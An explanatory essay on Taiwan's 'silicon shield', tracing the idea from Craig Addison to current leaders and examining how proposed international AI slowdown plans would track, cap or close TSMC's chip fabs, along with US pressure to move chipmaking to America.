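# Taiwan's silicon shield and a cap on AI chip production

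## What the silicon shield is and where the idea came from

The silicon shield is the belief that the world's dependence on Taiwan's computer chips keeps the island safe. On this view, dependence deters China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan if China does attack. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23.5 million people, roughly 160 kilometres off China's coast. Its largest company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the processors that train and run the world's leading AI models.

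Some proposals for slowing AI development might require an output cap, which is an agreed limit on how many chips, or how much computing power in chips, may leave the factories in a given period. No one is known to have formally asked Taiwan to accept one. Many Taiwanese voters think the chips help deter a Chinese invasion. Taipei's likely answer depends on exactly what people there believe, and that belief is less definite than the name "silicon shield" suggests.

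### Why Taiwan wants a shield

The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan, but it claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a country, but is its strongest backer and biggest arms supplier (Bodeen, 2025, *Taiwan's president praises TSMC's $165 billion pledge to build semiconductor foundries*). The legal basis for that support is the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979 after Washington switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. Under the Act, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and regards any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter of grave concern, but American troops are not obliged to fight.

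The United States has mostly declined to say whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the practice on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022), but said Chinese coercion had thrown it a little out of balance. President Biden said more than once that he would defend the island. In 2023, an interviewer asked Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, what the real American policy was. She did not answer the question, but thanked the United States for its support and said that people are responsible for protecting their own homeland.

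Taiwan has a powerful friend in the United States but no defense treaty with it. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, a 2026 book chapter, the political scientist Roger Liu describes chips and related technology as assets that can partly make up for the alliance instruments Taiwan lacks. If the United States will not promise to defend them, Taiwanese people have good reason to look for an interest that would lead it to do so anyway, and the silicon shield offers one.

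### Two claims under one name

People use "silicon shield" for two different claims, and it helps to keep them apart.

One argument for the silicon shield is that China will not attack Taiwan because an attack would cut off chips that the Chinese economy needs. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu wrote in Asia Times in late 2025 that China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan.

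The other argument is that Washington will defend Taiwan because American industry and the US military need the chips too. Roger Liu cites US agencies' estimate that Taiwan supplies over 90 percent of American imports of advanced logic chips (chips that compute, unlike memory chips, which store data).

The claims rest on different countries' needs, so either can be true without the other. China could learn to make all its own chips while America still relied on Taiwan, or the reverse. But the claims also interact. If Beijing expects the Americans to fight for the chips, it has a reason to hold back even if it needs no Taiwanese chips itself. If it doesn't, the shield depends entirely on what China itself would lose. Many people doubt one or both claims, including some in Taiwan. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) denied that any such shield exists.

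### Addison and the Kuwaiti oil fields

The phrase comes from Craig Addison, a journalist who edited the trade magazine *Electronic Business Asia* from 1994 to 1997. His article *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) appeared in the *International Herald Tribune* in September 2000, and his book *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack* followed in 2001.

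Addison modeled the idea on the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Addison thought the coalition acted more because of Kuwait's oil than for its stated purpose of rescuing a small country from a dictator. In 2000, Taiwan was the world's third-largest producer of information technology hardware, and American firms such as Dell, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco relied on its factories. Addison reasoned that if the United States would fight for oil, it would also fight for those factories.

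Addison grew more confident that the United States would defend Taiwan. In the 2000 article he called American policy "intentionally vague" and military action to defend Taiwan "highly probable". In May 2001, previewing the book in the Taipei Times (2001), he wrote that "US intervention in a cross-strait conflict is certain." Between the two articles, President George W. Bush had said that the US military would protect Taiwan. Addison read this as a sign that Bush might have grasped how closely the two economies were linked, but one presidential remark was thin support for such certainty.

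Addison argued from the start that China would be deterred, but for a different reason from the one people give now. Roy is therefore nearly right to treat the claim about America as Addison's original and the claim about China as a later update. Addison wrote that a strike on Taiwan's factories would indirectly hit American companies and throw the global technology economy into disorder, and that a leader trained as an engineer, as President Jiang Zemin was, would understand this. He expected China to hold back because of the damage to others and how they might respond, and made little of China's own need for Taiwanese chips.

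The Kuwait comparison has a weakness. An army that recaptures an oil field can put out the fires and start pumping again, but a chip factory would probably be worth very little after a war to whoever held it. TSMC's chairman later presented this as a point in Taiwan's favour. If so, the need for chips gives America a strong motive to prevent a war and a weaker one to keep fighting after the factories have stopped.

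The 2001 preview described Taiwan as only the fourth-largest producer of semiconductors. Addison was thinking mostly of its notebook computers, computer parts and networking gear, along with its foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. Taiwan had nothing close to a monopoly, but Addison still thought it had a shield, and that the shield was growing stronger every year.

Addison returned to the subject in a documentary, which the Taipei Times (2009) reviewed under the title *Silicon Shield: Two Chinas, One World*. He released an updated version in 2022, by which time many more people had learned where chips come from because of a worldwide shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic. The newspaper's reviewer of the new version thought the idea was as relevant as ever, but questioned the film's suggestion that the shield, and not the US military, had kept the Taiwan Strait crisis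 of 1995 and 1996 from escalating. The reviewer also regretted that the film included no view from Beijing.

### What Taiwan's leaders have said

In a 2021 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, President Tsai called the semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" that "allows Taiwan to protect itself and others" (reprinted by Taiwan's Presidential Office as *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy*, 2021). This is the clearest presidential endorsement of the idea, but it is limited. The threat she names in that sentence is authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains. She does not write that China's need for chips will deter it from attacking, or that America will defend Taiwan because of them. Her case for helping Taiwan rests mainly on democracy and geography. Taiwan sits in the chain of islands running from northern Japan to Borneo, and she warns that its fall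 would upset the security of the whole western Pacific. She discusses chips in one paragraph and mentions them again near the end.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, gave the fullest statement of the claim about China in a CNN interview in July 2022, days before Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. The interviewer objected that the factories might tempt Beijing to invade instead of deterring it. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu answered. He said a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) needs constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software diagnosis, so it would stop running after an invasion. He added that Chinese customers made up about 10 percent of TSMC's business and that an invasion would suddenly take away their most advanced components, so "people will think twice on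 this".

But Liu also said that chips would probably not be the most important concern in a war, since an invasion would overturn the whole international order. He said an invasion would bring losses on every side, and he made no prediction about American troops. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, responded with a similar but broader point, that the world would suffer if something happened to Taiwan.

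Tsai kept the theme of dependence but dropped the military metaphor. In a speech that the Taipei Times (2022) quoted in December of that year, she said that reliance on Taiwan's chips was "not a risk" but the key to reorganising the global industry. A year later, she was asked whether the United States would be less likely to defend Taiwan if chip production moved to America. *President Tsai interviewed by The New York Times DealBook Summit* (2023), published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, records her reply: "We have more than semiconductors to be valuable." She then said that Taiwan's chip clusters could not be "rebuilt or replaced by elsewhere". Her first remark plays down the shield, but her second appeals to the condition it depends on, replaceability, meaning how much of Taiwan's lost output others could make and how soon.

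Her successor, Lai Ching-te, who took office in 2024, has mostly avoided the phrase in his statements to foreign audiences. He has had to speak about chips, though, because the United States is pressing Taiwan to move production there. TSMC has committed $165 billion to plants in Arizona. In December 2025, an interviewer for the same DealBook forum asked him whether making more chips in America would raise or lower Taiwan's value to Washington. In the Presidential Office's transcript, *President Lai interviewed by The New York Times DealBook Summit* (2025), he replied "with humility" that Taiwan's chip sector is "a global asset" and part of an ecosystem to which several countries contribute, but did not say whether Taiwan's value would rise or fall. Asked earlier in the interview how confident he was that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid, he cited the Taiwan Relations Act, President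 Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and growing cooperation under President Trump, but did not mention chips.

In the interview, however, Lai also recalled that Taiwan debated around 2000 whether to let its advanced chipmaking move to China, and decided against it. He said Taiwan would not be what it is today if the industry had moved. The factories' location clearly matters to him for reasons beyond commerce.

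His remarks in 2026 combine the same themes. In May he likened chips and AI to the coal and steel on which Europe built its peace, according to DIGITIMES's *Semiconductors and AI are pillars of Taiwan's global prosperity, says Taiwanese president*. In June the Taiwanese reporter 高 (2026) reported in *台積電的心和根都在台灣* that he said TSMC's heart and roots are in Taiwan, and that Taiwan gains the most when the company expands abroad. In September he told an audience that Taiwan's chip industry rests on democracy and the rule of law and keeps its promises to supply the world, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). On 15 October he stated the premise of the silicon shield, that the world will rely on Taiwan more as demand for AI grows, but not its conclusion that this reliance protects Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's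 semiconductor capabilities* (2026).

The 2025 Taipei Times opinion piece gives one reason to avoid the term "silicon shield": it makes Taiwan's friends look as if they care more about electronics than about 23 million people, and makes the Taiwanese look as if they are holding the world hostage. Former TSMC vice-president Chen Chien-pang said in an interview published as Taiwan FactCheck Center's *台積電赴美建廠,技術外流* that the company must never use the name, because its senior managers have never wanted to be on the front line of a chip war. A third reason, inferred from the timing, is that Washington is demanding factories, and a Taiwanese president who called those factories the island's protection would be publicly giving a motive for refusing.

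Lower-ranking officials have been less careful. The head of Taiwan's National Development Council, the government's economic planning body, told legislators that the chip industry, and now the AI industry, shield the country, according to AI Taiwan's *Taiwan to focus on silicon photonics, build new economic shield*. A state-run archive of national culture, 國家文化記憶庫, uses the term "silicon shield" in the English title of its article *護國神山* (2026). The Chinese title, "the sacred mountain that protects the nation", is a nickname for TSMC and the chip industry. Lai's silence about the term is therefore weak evidence that his government has given up the idea.

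### How an AI accelerator gets made

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models, such as the processors Nvidia sells to data centres. "Chip" is a simplification, because a finished accelerator contains several pieces of silicon from different companies, often in different countries.

Making a chip begins with design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and American firms lead in both the design work and the software. Like most of its rivals, Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories and sends its finished designs to a foundry.

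The foundry, usually TSMC, turns the design into a set of masks, which work like photographic stencils, and uses them to print the circuit layer by layer onto a silicon disc called a wafer. For the finest layers it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A wafer takes months to go through the fab. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and much of TSMC's advantage comes from keeping it high on processes that others struggle to run at all.

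Memory comes from elsewhere. An AI processor is only as fast as its supply of data, so memory chips, stacked on top of each other, sit right beside it. South Korean companies lead in making these stacks, and the American firm Micron makes them too. (Lai's DealBook sketch of the industry credits Korea with flash memory, which is a different kind and is not what sits next to the processor.)

The next step is advanced packaging, which is needed to join the processor and memory into a working accelerator. A machine cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies, and the packaging plant mounts the processor dies and memory stacks close together on a base with extremely fine wiring.

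Taiwan dominates chip fabrication and is a leader in packaging. According to Taipei Times' *Cabinet eyes NT$2.66tn chip industry*, the Taiwanese cabinet aims to strengthen the island's lead in foundry work and in packaging and testing, and to make it one of the top two in chip design. Having these steps close together is also an advantage. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry, covering design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing, and describes the cluster as hard to copy.

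Taiwan depends on other countries too. The same analysis lists what it cannot do without: ASML's machines, gallium and germanium that come almost entirely from Chinese companies, and helium. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until war in the region halted production. Roger Liu observes that Taiwan does not control many of the industry's chokepoints (steps held by one or a few suppliers that others cannot soon replace), though it does have the most strategically sensitive fabrication step.

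### Ninety percent of what?

Nearly everyone who writes about the silicon shield says that Taiwan makes 90 percent of something. The something varies. Bodeen has more than 90 percent of "advanced computer chip production". Global Voices' *Chipmaker giant TSMC's USD 100 billion U.S. investment deal unnerves many Taiwanese* (2025) gives roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips and 65 percent of all the world's chips. Set beside the better-specified estimates, the figures look like this:

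| Taiwan's share | Share of what | Process generation | Date | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 92% | the world's most advanced logic chips | below 10 nanometres | 2023 | US International Trade Commission, in Liu |
| over a third | all the world's logic chips | all | 2023 | same |
| about 21% | the world's total chipmaking capacity | all | 2023 | same |
| about 90% | the advanced logic chips that AI requires | none given | May 2026 | Stimson Center |
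| 60 to 65% | "the world's" chips | none given | 2025 | Asia Times, Global Voices |

A process generation is a version of chip manufacturing technology. Chipmakers name generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same space.

The 60 percent figure in the last row cannot be Taiwan's share of all chips made, because Taiwan has only 21 percent of the world's capacity. It was most likely Taiwan's share of the foundry market, which excludes companies that manufacture their own designs. People probably dropped that qualification as they repeated the number.

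The 92 percent figure is the best specified, but it needs the most care. Its 10-nanometre cut-off includes several generations, and the leading edge (the newest processes in volume production) has advanced beyond it; Roger Liu gives 5 and 3 nanometres as examples. The estimate is also three years old, and TSMC has since begun production in Arizona. The Stimson Center figure is recent and covers the right product, but it doesn't specify a process generation. Together, the figures suggest that Taiwan has about a fifth of the world's chipmaking capacity and makes roughly nine tenths of the advanced processors that AI accelerators need. The nine tenths is the relevant share for a cap on AI chips, though the fifth may matter more to a Chinese car factory or washing-machine maker.

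### From being needed to making more

The silicon shield, if it works, protects Taiwan because others would suffer if its chip output stopped. How much they would suffer depends on how hard the chips are to replace, so the idea doesn't require Taiwan to make any particular number of them. A country could be well protected by making a small quantity of something vital that nobody else could make, but not by making huge quantities of something everybody could make. Addison believed in the shield when Taiwan ranked fourth in semiconductors.

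People in Taiwan nevertheless tend to measure the shield by output and by where the factories are. Eric Chu, then chairman of the opposition Kuomintang, told FTV News in March 2025 that TSMC's new American plants would greatly reduce the shield's function and cut the sacred mountain in half. The cabinet's industry plan aims for NT$2.66 trillion in chip output by 2028, with half of the chips made in Taiwan using advanced processes, and lists national security among the benefits. People use these measures partly because replaceability is hard to observe before a crisis, while output and market share are in the news every quarter. Output and dependence on Taiwan have also risen together for 25 years, so it is natural to assume that cutting output would reduce dependence.

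Moving a fab to Arizona gives someone else the ability to make what Taiwan makes. A production cap that bound every producer could instead leave Taiwan making fewer chips while the world still had nowhere else to get them. It is unclear whether people who have learned to judge their safety by the size of the industry would see the difference, or trust it to last.

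## What proposals to limit AI chips would ask of Taiwan

Three plans proposed since late 2025 would put TSMC and the rest of the world's AI chip supply under outside control. One would let fabs keep running under inspection, another would have the United States and China jointly decide where the chips go, and the third would close the fabs. None of them centers on an output cap, though parts of two come close to one. Explicit limits on how many chips a fab may make appear mostly in technical papers about how countries could check on each other.

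The planners focus on chips because chips are easier to control than ideas. Anyone can carry a better training method across a border, but a leading AI model needs thousands of expensive accelerators, and very few places make them. A limit on production would also have a quick effect. In May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported that company leaders consistently say manufacturing capacity for AI chips is holding back their plans. It also quoted an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, about TSMC reaching its capacity limits. TSMC already limits the world's supply when it decides how fast to build, and a treaty would take away some of its control over that decision.

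### Production continues, under watch

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. Their agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would rule out training even some models that are now far behind the best.

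The chip rules are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Members of the agreement would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they left production, and keep all large groups of chips in monitored facilities. A group is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a related draft treaty on its website. The treaty's notes cover factories in more detail and include suggestions for monitoring the production of memory and processor dies, then packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as ASML's lithography machines. According to the notes, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. A global regime would therefore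 need many of its factory inspectors at a few sites in Taiwan.

Under this treaty, TSMC could go on making AI chips. Chip sales to member countries would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. The drafters reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can make chips for many, so a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. The rule would affect TSMC whenever it wanted to expand, because each new fab needs machines from abroad. A government that stayed out would be worse off, since members could not sell it chips or equipment. TSMC's former chairman has said that a fab cut off from its foreign suppliers would stop running. If so, Taiwan could hardly stay outside a treaty that the Netherlands, Japan and the United States had joined.

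If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the notes suggest banning all production of new AI chips as a fallback. Taiwan could therefore comply fully with inspectors and still lose the business because buyers elsewhere were smuggling chips. The notes describe a ban as less desirable because the world would lose the benefits of chips that people could use safely.

Critics who worry more about AI have asked why the fabs should be kept at all. Scher and colleagues concede that if chips and factories stay in place, a country that broke the agreement could move fast, whereas rebuilding a decommissioned supply chain might take a decade or more. They accept this risk to make the agreement easier to adopt, and rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate for it.

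Even without a production limit, the agreement could shrink TSMC's orders. Companies buy accelerators partly to train ever larger models, which would become illegal. They also buy them to run existing models, which would stay legal, so demand might fall less than one would expect from the ban.

### More chips, jointly controlled

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a very different plan in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is written as a year-by-year story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

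The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed co-author, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move both into data centres that each side could audit. Alexander thinks controlling the supply of new chips is easy because only a few factories can make AI chips. He names TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, and writes that all the factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two governments would "simply tell" the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to make sure they did.

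Alexander says something like this already exists, and that the deal would tighten the rules and let both countries take part in the auditing. At TSMC, that seems to mean Chinese inspectors inside Taiwanese fabs, though Taiwan tries to keep its most advanced chipmaking from China.

Astral Codex Ten's follow-up, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the rules. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and submit to inspections. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States halt their work. Alexander compares this to the way America regulates Xanax, and guesses that it would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries to about the 95th. His guess may be fair for Nvidia, but TSMC would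 be answering to two foreign governments, unlike an American Xanax factory, which answers to its own.

Plan A's shared ceiling on computing power applies to the companies that train AI, not to the fabs, and its designers want the world to build more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that some AI progress is useful during a slowdown because more capable models can help with safety research. The co-author would rather get that progress from more chips, which inspectors can watch, than from better algorithms, which will leak. The co-author's rough personal estimate is a 95 percent chance of a great future with a well-executed ten-year Plan A, and 50 percent with a ten-year slowdown that relies on "harsh compute caps".

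Plan A might be good for TSMC's sales, though it includes some limits. In the scenario, governments ban compute-intensive AI research for about six months in 2029, according to the supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan*. Later they restrict how fast new computing power and robots can be put into use, and auction permits for the scarce capacity, according to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Restrictions on use would affect TSMC through its customers' orders.

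The part most like an output cap concerns ordinary phones and computers. The planners estimate that someone could train a leading model by linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten reports that if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, in which they fix a total and let firms buy and sell shares of it. They might also, or instead, have the chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. These measures would directly affect TSMC, which makes the processors for a great many phones and laptops. At current growth rates, governments would not need to consider them until the mid-2030s, and there would be no limit on redesigned chips.

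Some people who like Plan A would go further and heavily restrict the supply of chips from the start, so that a lack of hardware would slow improvements in algorithms. That variant would centre on an output cap, but no one has worked it out in the same detail.

If Plan A fails, it could also leave Taiwan's chip factories more valuable, and more exposed, than before. The co-author reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. To limit the damage, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy its machines before the other side seized them. If the machines were destroyed, anyone who wanted to rebuild would need fabs, and the best ones would probably still be in Taiwan.

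### Closing the fabs

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, April 2026) makes the most direct demand. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants to halt AI progress by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. He presents this as a way to avoid choosing between mass surveillance and letting terrorists use AI to build biological weapons, since there would be no need to monitor how people use AI hardware if no one had it.

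Krueger would prefer a serious international commitment that lets countries check on each other. Governments could buy out the companies involved and pay people who handed over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, including many engineers in Taiwan, to stop anyone from secretly restarting production.

He doesn't say exactly how much of TSMC would close. He writes about shutting down much of the operations of leading hardware companies, and says consumers could lose a decade of progress in AI hardware and miss little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved. A reader asked whether he meant all of TSMC and assumed he didn't. The answer matters a great deal to Taiwan, because if TSMC still made older phone chips, it would keep many of its workers but lose most of what makes it irreplaceable.

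Reopening might also be hard. Krueger himself points out that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips, and that only the company as a whole does. If so, a fab that stood empty for ten years while its staff retired or moved on would be of little use as reserve capacity. The buyout would compensate shareholders for that loss, but he offers Taiwan nothing for losing any protection the chips provide.

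One argument against dismantling, unrelated to Taiwan, is that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage if the rest of the world had given up its chips, whereas it would gain little if monitored chips were still plentiful.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a milder plan than Krueger's, a "Chip Production Moratorium" that would pause the making of new AI chips worldwide but leave existing ones alone. They expected AI computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2030, so most of the hardware that dangerous AI might need did not yet exist, and stopping production early would do much to prevent such AI. They also say that a moratorium could be imposed unilaterally as a last resort, and they list the fragility of chipmaking among the factors that make it feasible. Since the most important fabs are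 in Taiwan, a country that imposed a moratorium alone would largely be imposing it on Taiwan.

### Where the output cap is

The proposals contain four demands: tracking chips, capping their number, freezing the construction of new fabs, and closing existing ones. The last column of the table shows how Barnett and colleagues grade the readiness of methods for checking compliance. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, and "medium" means that the method would take significant effort to implement.

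| Demand | Scher and colleagues and the related treaty | Plan A | Krueger | Readiness of checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track chips from the factory | Yes | Yes | Existing chips, to collect them | High, for tracking shipments |
| Cap the number made | No figure given | Possibly, for consumer chips | No, the aim is zero | Medium |
| Freeze new fabs | Partly, through control of equipment | No | Yes, in effect | High |
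| Close fabs | Production ban as a fallback | No | Yes | High |

The demands would affect the silicon shield differently. Tracking would leave Taiwan's output unchanged, a cap would reduce it without creating a rival, a freeze would stop it from growing, and closure would end the production that others depend on.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They found production caps in only two, the MIRI agreement and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The MIRI agreement only loosely qualifies, because the rule they describe from it requires production to halt only at fabs that inspectors cannot track, and so doesn't limit fabs that cooperate. They found fab inspections in three other proposals, so by their count no proposal combines a production cap with the fab inspections that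 would check it, although six of the eight include some way of tracking production.

The grades in the table create an incentive to close fabs rather than cap their output. Satellites and electricity monitoring can show that a fab has shut down, but checking that a working fab has made 900,000 accelerators and not 1.1 million requires people inside it, looking at records that TSMC guards closely. Two governments that distrust each other may prefer closure because it is easier to verify, even if a cap would suit Taiwan much better.

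### Counting chips at a fab

Barnett and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check either that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips or that it makes only authorised designs. They don't give a procedure, but one can be inferred from how accelerators are made.

Inspectors would first have to agree on what to count. A cap on the number of chips would let total computing power keep rising as each generation gets faster, while a cap on computing power, perhaps measured in H100 equivalents, would force the number of chips down. Under the second kind of cap, if a new accelerator had twice the computing power of the old one, TSMC could make only half as many, and its AI business would shrink with each improvement in design.

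Wafers are the easiest thing to count inside a fab, but the count gives only a rough estimate of how many working dies the fab produces. Suppose a wafer holds 60 of the largest processor dies. At a yield of 60 percent, 10,000 wafers produce 360,000 working dies, and at 80 percent they produce 480,000. An inspector who knew the number of wafers but not the yield could be wrong by a third. TSMC would not want its competitors to learn the yield.

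Counting chips after packaging avoids much of the uncertainty about yield. Every accelerator needs a known number of memory stacks, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them. If a design uses eight stacks and the three companies have delivered eight million for it, there can be at most a million finished accelerators, whatever TSMC's yield was. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that leading accelerators use, so the chips could be counted at a few plants. According to the online notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A line that had reached its limit for AI chips could in principle switch to phone chips, though probably at a lower profit.

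Inspectors could also count the chips installed in data centres and compare the total with what the factories had reported. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes such visits, with security cameras to make sure that declared chips are not moved. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares these inspections to those under START, the nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, and says that they could begin almost immediately with current technology.

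Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could run a secret fab capable of making leading AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If they are right, inspecting the known plants would cover nearly all production of these chips. But they assess only technical feasibility and explicitly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which make up most of the difficulty for Taiwan.

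Inspections could expose trade secrets, which is a more serious difficulty than whether inspectors can count the chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a supposedly trustless deal still requires each side to trust that the other will not use inspections to gather intelligence. He is writing about Washington and Beijing, but Taiwan would have the most to lose. Krueger says concerted Chinese industrial espionage failed because TSMC's expertise is so spread out, and regular access to the factory floor would give Beijing another chance to acquire it.

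Inspectors who work for neither government might help. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect company secrets. The study is mainly about whether people can trust the hardware, but the same arrangement could suit a cap on the number of chips. A neutral body could report that TSMC was under its limit without revealing the company's yield to either government. The study also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

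### Taiwan's place in the proposed bodies

Scher and colleagues would give control of their agreement to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. They expect that others may join, including states with "specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan fits that description better than almost anywhere else, but they do not mention it in their main text, and they want few governments to be able to change the agreement. Under Plan A, other countries would join later as what Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He adds that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI. This overlooks Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. Krueger does not describe a governing body.

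None of the three proposals offers Taiwan a production quota, meaning a guaranteed share of the chips the world agrees to make. Plan A would give middle powers that joined a share of computing power, data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and part of the wealth those systems produce. These benefits might be worth a lot, but none of them preserves Taiwan's role in making chips, which is the source of its bargaining position.

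The proposals don't offer Taiwan a security guarantee either. Scher and colleagues come closest when they list "security" among the benefits that could encourage countries to join, but they don't say what kind or who would provide it. The agreement would be led by China, which threatens Taiwan, and the United States, which won't say whether it would defend the island. A Chinese promise not to attack or an American promise to fight would be a far larger concession than anything else in the agreement.

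It is unclear whether Taiwan could sign the agreement MIRI proposes. The plan is for a coalition of states led by the United States and China, and neither recognises Taiwan as a state. China would probably object to Taiwan joining under its own name and might insist on signing for it. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", so there are ways around the problem, but China would have to agree to one and could ask for something in return.

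English-language sources record no response from Taiwan's government to any of the three proposals. The government has had little reason to respond, since Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and even in the scenario Plan A describes, politicians do not take the idea seriously until 2028 or 2029.

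## American demands to move chip production out of Taiwan, 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the United States has pressed Taiwan to allow far more of its advanced chipmaking in America. This differs from demanding an output cap, because Washington wants more chips and disputes only where companies make them. Still, the dispute is the most direct recent test of what Taipei will give up. Taipei has answered fairly consistently that Taiwanese companies may build a great deal abroad as long as production at home keeps growing and the newest processes start in Taiwan.

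### TSMC's pledge of March 2025

TSMC's American project began in 2020, when the company announced a single fab in Phoenix, Arizona, for $12 billion, according to 黃俊凱 (2026), *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*. The project later qualified for up to $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. By the start of 2025 TSMC had committed $65 billion. In March it pledged another $100 billion at an announcement with President Trump, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*. This brought the plan to six fabs and two advanced packaging plants. Without a packaging plant nearby, the Arizona fabs have to send their dies elsewhere to be made into finished AI accelerators.

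Taiwan's government did not try to stop the investment but set a condition. On 12 March, Liu Chin-ching, head of the National Development Council, told legislators that an "N-1" rule would apply, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC’s U.S. investment* (2025). Under this rule, a plant abroad must be at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan (N). Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC as a "protection fee" to Washington.

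### Half of which chips?

On 28 September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called in an interview for a fifty-fifty split in chipmaking between Taiwan and the United States. Denny Roy, writing in Asia Times, took this to mean that Taiwan should move half of its manufacturing capability to America. More recently, Lutnick has called for half of the leading-edge chips that Americans use to come from American plants.

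The two versions can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that the world makes 100 leading-edge chips, of which Taiwan makes 90, and that Americans use 60. The first version would then cover 30 chips, half of what Americans use, and the second would cover 45, half of what Taiwan makes. More importantly, America could reach the first target by adding plants while Taiwan's own output stayed level or rose, whereas the second, read literally, means that Taiwan makes less.

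Lutnick argued that the split would make Taiwan safer. He pointed out that Taiwan is 80 miles from a country that openly says it will take the island. If Taiwan had 95 percent of the chipmaking, he asked, "how am I going to get it to protect you?" He seems to have meant that the United States could not fight a war for Taiwan if the war cut off America's chip supply. This reverses the silicon shield argument, because it treats dependence on Taiwan's chips as something that would stop America from fighting.

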